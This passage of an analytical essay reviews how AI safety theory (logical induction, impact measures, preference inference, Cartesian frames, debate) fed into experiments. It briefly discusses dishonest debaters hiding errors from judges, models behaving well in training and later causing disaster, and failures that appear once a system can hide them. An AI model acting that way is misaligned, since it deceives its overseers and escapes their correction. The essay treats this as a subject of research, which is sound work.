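Later theorists used the 2021 theorems directly. Turner and Tadepalli generalized the orbit argument, and Krakovna and Kramar applied the generalized version to trained agents. The theorems are a weak example of a formal result giving experiments a problem to study, because Omohundro and Bostrom had already posed the question in prose. Instrumental Choices and ShutdownMod both cite the theorems as background, and Instrumental Choices takes its tasks from the informal thesis.

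Researchers rarely use the retargetability theorem or the result on trained agents in experiments. The result on trained agents gives a numerical prediction that they could check, but none of the experiments described here was set up to do so.

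## Formal results that experiments rarely used, and the proposed reasons

The numerical prediction about trained agents dates from 2023, so somebody may still test it. Logical induction, impact measures, a theorem about inferring preferences, and Cartesian frames all appeared earlier, between 2016 and 2020, and few experimenters have used any of them. AI safety via debate, from 2018, is a useful comparison because it also began with a formal argument, but experimenters have run it many times with people and language models.

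### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner who hasn't worked out the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

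*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a reasoner that can do this. The paper treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow process proves more theorems. The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if, roughly, no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

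Many sensible properties follow from this one condition. For example, suppose the price of a conjecture keeps falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60 cents. A trader who never holds more than one share can buy at each low and sell at each high, gaining at least 20 cents every time. If the swings continued forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the criterion rules out, so the price must settle. A similar argument gives the 10% for distant digits of pi, if no efficient method can predict them.

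The paper also gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing resources and doesn't prioritize which questions to spend them on. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task. An engineer with a fixed amount of computation therefore can't use the theory to work out how good the probabilities would be.

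Three searches of a preprint server and one web search found no experiment that used logical induction to train or evaluate a machine learning system, though so few searches could easily have missed one. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm, and its developer put simplicity ahead of efficiency. Its example program updates beliefs about a few sentences, such as "the sky is blue".

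### Betting against language-model forecasters

The most closely related experiments test whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. Nobody can check a forecast about 2028 yet, but if a model gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 70% chance that it won't, at least one of those probabilities is wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then to the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but changed its decision when the record got worse. The paper cites *Logical Induction* once, in its discussion of limitations, for the claim that a program with unlimited time can find certain inconsistencies, but the experiments don't use that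 claim.

Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, came much closer to the mathematics of logical induction. They treat a model's forecasts as market prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If the model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

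This is zero when $p + q = 1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but those forecasts give a profit of about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

The team applied ten such rules to forecasts from eight language models. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of the pairs built from prediction-market questions. On those questions, violations of one conditional-probability rule correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error across the models. Violations of other rules correlated much more weakly with error, and a few correlations on a second set of questions were negative. The strong correlation may arise simply because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

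The researchers then tried to use the trader's bets to correct the forecasts. This made a model more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. They point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

Both methods judge beliefs by whether a trader could exploit them, but the consistency checks are simpler. Paleka and colleagues choose questions with a known logical relation and calculate a single profit, whereas the traders in logical induction can use any efficient strategy over unlimited time. Their profit formula assumes a type of automated market that the economist Robin Hanson designed. The idea of testing beliefs by betting goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Paleka and colleagues do not cite *Logical Induction*.

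At least one person behind the consistency checks knew about logical induction. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, one of the two lead authors, had co-written a theoretical paper earlier the same year. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) proposed a way to bet on statements that may never be settled, and presented it as an alternative to Garrabrant's framework. The team still designed its measure without logical induction. Knowing the theory may have changed how Pallavi Sudhir thought about forecasts, but the older betting arguments were enough to produce the method.

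### Impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. In an example from Turner's thesis, a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalize that. Designers can't list every such mistake, so researchers looked for a general penalty.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It penalizes an agent for making situations unreachable, compared with what the agent could still reach if it had done nothing. If an action makes 4 of 10 reachable situations unreachable, the penalty is 0.4. Breaking a vase makes every situation with that vase intact unreachable, while moving it makes very few situations unreachable.

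The agent's incentives depended on what the penalty used as a comparison. In one of their small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the penalty compares the present with a world where the agent never acted, the agent has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.

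Relative reachability requires a list of the possible states, or an estimate of which ones the agent can reach. Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, tracks how well the agent could pursue some other goals instead. In its simplest form the agent maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing.

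Suppose a factory robot can save 2 points of effort by driving through some wet paint. If it does nothing, it could earn 10 points on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another. After driving through the paint, it could earn only 6 and 4, an average change of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 3 points, which is more than the shortcut saves. Stealing a master key that raised what the robot could earn to 14 and 8 would carry the same penalty, because the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner's interest in these effects led him to the power-seeking theorems.

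The auxiliary goals can be random. In Turner's grid worlds, agents behaved cautiously even when these goals contained no information about what the designer wanted. Turner and his colleagues also ran a test in SafeLife, a set of puzzles that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. An agent has to build or remove some patterns and can easily wreck others. SafeLife has too many states to list, so they used a single random auxiliary goal, calculated from a compressed version of what the agent saw. Turner reports that the agent avoided many side effects without doing worse at its task.

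This applied the formula directly in an environment much larger than the first ones. Turner also linked the formula to assistance games in a later chapter of his thesis, where an AI acts before it knows its objective and a person tells it the objective afterwards. The AI does best by keeping its options open for a range of plausible objectives, which gives a reason for penalizing lost options.

No well-known experiment applies either penalty to a language-model agent, although these agents now work on real files and accounts. This judgement rests on general familiarity with the literature, and a dedicated search might find one. Doing nothing is harder to define for an agent in a conversation, and a language model doesn't normally come with estimates of how well it could pursue a set of unrelated goals. Developers also have simpler protections, such as having the agent ask permission before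 deleting anything, keeping backups and giving the agent an isolated copy of the system.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants. They describe a person's policy $\pi$ as the result of a planner $p$, the way the person turns wishes into actions, applied to a reward function $R$:

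$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only a person's policy $\pi$. If someone on a diet eats a slice of cake, she may want the cake and choose well, want to avoid it and always choose the worst action for her own wishes, or want nothing and follow a fixed habit. Each explanation can fit everything she ever does, so more observations don't help the observer choose between them.

The theorem shows that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation. Given a short description of the policy, it takes only a few more symbols to describe a perfectly rational planner and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. This explanation is therefore almost as simple as the simplest one possible, and so are the perversely irrational and indifferent ones. The realistic explanation, with human wishes and human biases, may well be more complicated than all of them. So an observer also needs some assumption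 about how people's choices relate to their wishes.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a network to learn a simulated person's planner from demonstrations in grid worlds. They cited the theorem as the reason they needed further assumptions. In one version they assumed that the person was close to optimal, and in another that the observer already knew the rewards for some tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network approximated planning so poorly that the harm outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

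The theorem also applies to ordinary reward modelling. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a constant $k$ that multiplies each difference in reward, and developers assume $k$ is positive. Reversing the signs of $k$ and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't rule out labellers who consistently pick the answer they like less. Developers don't generally worry about that case, but milder versions are common. If labellers are impressed by confident prose, the data alone don't show whether they value confidence or are making a mistake.

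### Cartesian frames

Most models of an agent begin by specifying where the agent ends and its environment begins. Scott Garrabrant presented *Cartesian frames* in a series of posts in 2020 as a way to compare different choices of that boundary. A frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. In an example adapted from Garrabrant, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella and the environment determines the weather.

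| Agent's option | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Rain, umbrella | Sun, umbrella |
| Leave it at home | Rain, no umbrella | Sun, no umbrella |
| Take it only in rain | Rain, umbrella | Sun, no umbrella |
| Take it only in sun | Rain, no umbrella | Sun, umbrella |

With only the first two options, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but can't respond to the weather. Having all four options amounts to being able to observe the weather. In general, an agent can *observe* a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one when the fact is true and the other when it is false.

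It follows that an agent can't both observe a fact and fully control it. If an agent that could ring or silence an alarm could also observe it, the agent would have the option of silencing the alarm exactly when it rings and ringing it exactly when it is silent, which is impossible in any world. The definitions also allow someone to redraw the boundary between agent and environment, for instance by counting a robot's memory as part of its environment, and work out what the smaller agent can still control.

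No well-known experiment trains or measures a system using Cartesian frames, though a search might find an obscure one. A large language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, and its environment includes anyone who might reply, so nobody could write out its frame. The framework also doesn't imply that a trained system will behave one way rather than another, so it is hard to see what an experiment would test.

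### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei began *AI safety via debate* (2018) with a question from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A person may be unable to judge a difficult answer directly. In debate, two AI systems take turns arguing for different answers and try to expose each other's errors, and the person judges the result.

A chess position shows why debate might work. If each side has 30 legal moves per turn and the game lasts another 40 moves in total, there are about $10^{59}$ ways to continue. A judge can't search them all, but two perfect players can each choose the best moves for their side. The judge then needs to check only one line of 40 moves to see who was right about the position. Formally, with perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with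 a polynomial amount of memory. If a single adviser, who may be dishonest, presents a proof instead, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

"AI Safety via Debate" included a small experiment with handwritten digits. A classifier served as the judge and saw only a few pixels of each image. Two programs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was 59.4% accurate when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% accurate when the programs chose the six. The programs could reveal only true pixel values, which made the honest program's task easier than it would be in a debate using words.

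Beth Barnes, Christiano and other OpenAI researchers then ran debates between people, and in 2020 they reported that a dishonest debater can present a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate. If an argument has 100 plausible steps and one is false, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The formal result avoids this problem by assuming that debaters can always find the best reply.

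Later experiments mostly used reading comprehension, with a judge who couldn't read the whole story. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of written arguments did not help people answer hard questions. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people. Their judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Accuracy was 48% for model judges without help and 76% with debate, and 60% and 88% for human judges.

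Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more kinds of tasks in the same year, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser who was assigned an answer at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On tasks where everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. This is a real limit, because the original hope was that debate would help a judge who has all the facts but can't reason well enough about them. Debate is easier to test with a hidden text, since a quotation can settle the point.

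The experiments also changed the theory of debate. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a much more powerful opponent. A 2025 version was designed to handle long arguments with hidden mistakes. Experiments did not lead to comparable corrections to logical induction or Cartesian frames.

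### Four reasons for neglect

People in the field give several reasons why experimenters neglect formal results. The table compares the five cases on some of them.

| Result | Is there something to run? | What must someone specify? | Do current systems pose the problem? | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Yes, but it is extremely slow | A formal language and a process that proves theorems | Partly | None found |
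| Impact measures | Yes | Auxiliary goals or states, and what doing nothing means | Yes | Grid worlds and SafeLife |
| Preference theorem | No | A link between wishes and behaviour | Yes | A close follow-up in grid worlds |
| Cartesian frames | No | Every option and possible world | Unclear | None known |
| Debate | Yes | A question, two debaters and a judge | Yes | Many |

The lack of an algorithm is a good explanation for why experiments rarely used Cartesian frames. It is a weaker explanation for logical induction, which has an algorithm that someone has implemented, but experimenters lacked a version that gave useful answers with a reasonable amount of computation. The preference theorem also provided no algorithm, yet it influenced an experiment within about a year by showing which assumptions a learning method would need.

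Relative reachability and utility indifference are hard to apply because they require a known state space or an explicit utility function. Turner and his colleagues overcame this obstacle in SafeLife by learning the necessary values, but impact measures still did not spread to language models, so the obstacle was evidently not the only reason.

Some of the problems theorists wrote about did not exist yet. In 2016, no deployed system could understand a shutdown request well enough to work around it. Side effects are now a practical problem, since an agent that edits files can easily delete the wrong one. Yet interest in impact measures did not return once such agents became common, so the absence of the problem was probably not the main reason for neglect. More likely, developers had less need for impact measures because permissions and backups handle many of the same accidents with less effort.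 Developers of forecasters can similarly compare past predictions with known outcomes, and reward modellers can assume that labellers usually prefer better answers. Debate has no equally simple substitute when a judge can't follow a difficult argument.

The shortage of people who work on both theory and experiments fits many of the facts. Turner wrote theorems and trained agents, and the creators of debate worked at a company with the equipment to test it. Several earlier cases of direct use also depended partly on researchers who did both. But such people may choose results that already look testable, so testability may partly explain their involvement. Doing both also isn't sufficient, since Pallavi Sudhir worked on theory close to logical induction and on a closely related experiment without connecting the two. Cheap substitutes and high computing costs explain more of the pattern than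 a lack of communication between theorists and experimenters.

### Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF

Christiano worked on theory and also led some of the most influential practical work. His explanation of why he chose RLHF gives some of the reasoning that reference lists omit. From 2015 onwards, he believed that the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people rate a model's actions by their expected consequences and train the model to take highly rated ones. He contrasted this with formally specifying a human utility function, corrigibility or low impact.

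He did not expect the simple version to be enough, because people can't always judge consequences well, and a model might behave well in training but later cause a disaster before anyone could correct it. He was interested in possible remedies, including training models on deliberately difficult cases and *iterated amplification*, in which AI assistants help people evaluate harder work. But most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. RLHF was meant to show it was practical, so that people would take the harder problems seriously.

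When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using an algorithm in place of human labellers. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to expand. Irving also joined in 2017 and wanted to begin with RLHF, then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he started the team that produced the 2019 language-model results.

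On this account, the formal proposals influenced RLHF because its developers hoped to build them next. Debate gave Irving a reason to train language models on human feedback, although the RLHF algorithm took nothing from the PSPACE result. Christiano does not trace his motive to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and he thinks much of the earlier alignment work would be necessary only if RLHF needed far too much human feedback. He gave this explanation years later, while defending RLHF against critics who thought it had done more harm than good, so he had some reason to stress its place in a long-term plan, but his early writing on the subject supports the dates.

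Christiano also thought that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. One critic replied that his work could then have made little difference. Christiano answered that doing something earlier matters, and that most contributions to science and engineering work this way. The same answer applies to theorists whose results someone else would eventually have found.

### Whether theory should have been more useful by now

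Researchers who think that most of the remaining work is empirical can still give Omohundro, Bostrom and others a great deal of credit for describing the problem. They doubt mathematical attempts to solve it before anyone can test the solution. Experiments expose mistaken assumptions, as the human debates did. Researchers also learn how to train and evaluate models by running experiments, though that skill rarely looks like an insight in a published paper. For example, readers may learn little about alignment from a paper on a model that criticizes another model's work, but the team that built the model can build a better one next year.

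Defenders of the formal work can point out that much of this experimental work made products better without clearly solving the problems that originally worried people. It may also be a poor guide to more capable systems. Physicists came to depend on mathematics when their everyday intuitions failed at very small scales. Something similar could happen as AI systems become better at planning and more consistent in their goals, because they would then be more like the ideal agents in the theorems. Theorists also study ideal agents because the mathematics of realistic ones is too hard at present. Turner adds in his thesis that researchers can't rely on trial and error when a mistake would cause human extinction, and that a solution may take many years of work that can't be done in parallel.

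The main disagreement is about whether dangerous failures will appear first in weaker systems, in a form that people can survive and study. If they will, experiments should catch most of them, and theory meant only for later systems will still rest on untested assumptions when those systems arrive. If some failures appear only once a system can hide them, good results on earlier systems could be misleading. The small number of experiments on logical induction is weak evidence for either view, because "Logical Induction" never claimed that its method would be practical.

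The history of debate gives the experimenters some support, because the method improved when people tried it and found that an assumption failed. That failure gave theorists a better problem to work on. Theorists who expect their work to matter for later systems could get some of the same benefit now by stating which simple experiment would show that an assumption is wrong. Krakovna and Kramar's prediction comes close to this, but work on Cartesian frames doesn't yet include anything similar.

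### Grades

Experiments have rarely used logical induction. The consistency checks on language-model forecasters arose independently of it, because they rely on older betting arguments and a known market formula.

Experimenters used impact measures directly in grid worlds and, for attainable utility preservation, in SafeLife. These methods are little used outside that small area.

The 2019 study of human biases used the preference-inference theorem directly, to determine which kinds of assumptions its method needed. The theorem also explains, in hindsight, why reward modelling has to assume something about labellers. Experiments have rarely used Cartesian frames.

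The debate experiments run versions of the procedure from the 2018 paper. Researchers have not tested the PSPACE theorem, which assumes perfect debaters. Debate gave Irving a reason to work on RLHF for language models but contributed nothing to the algorithm.
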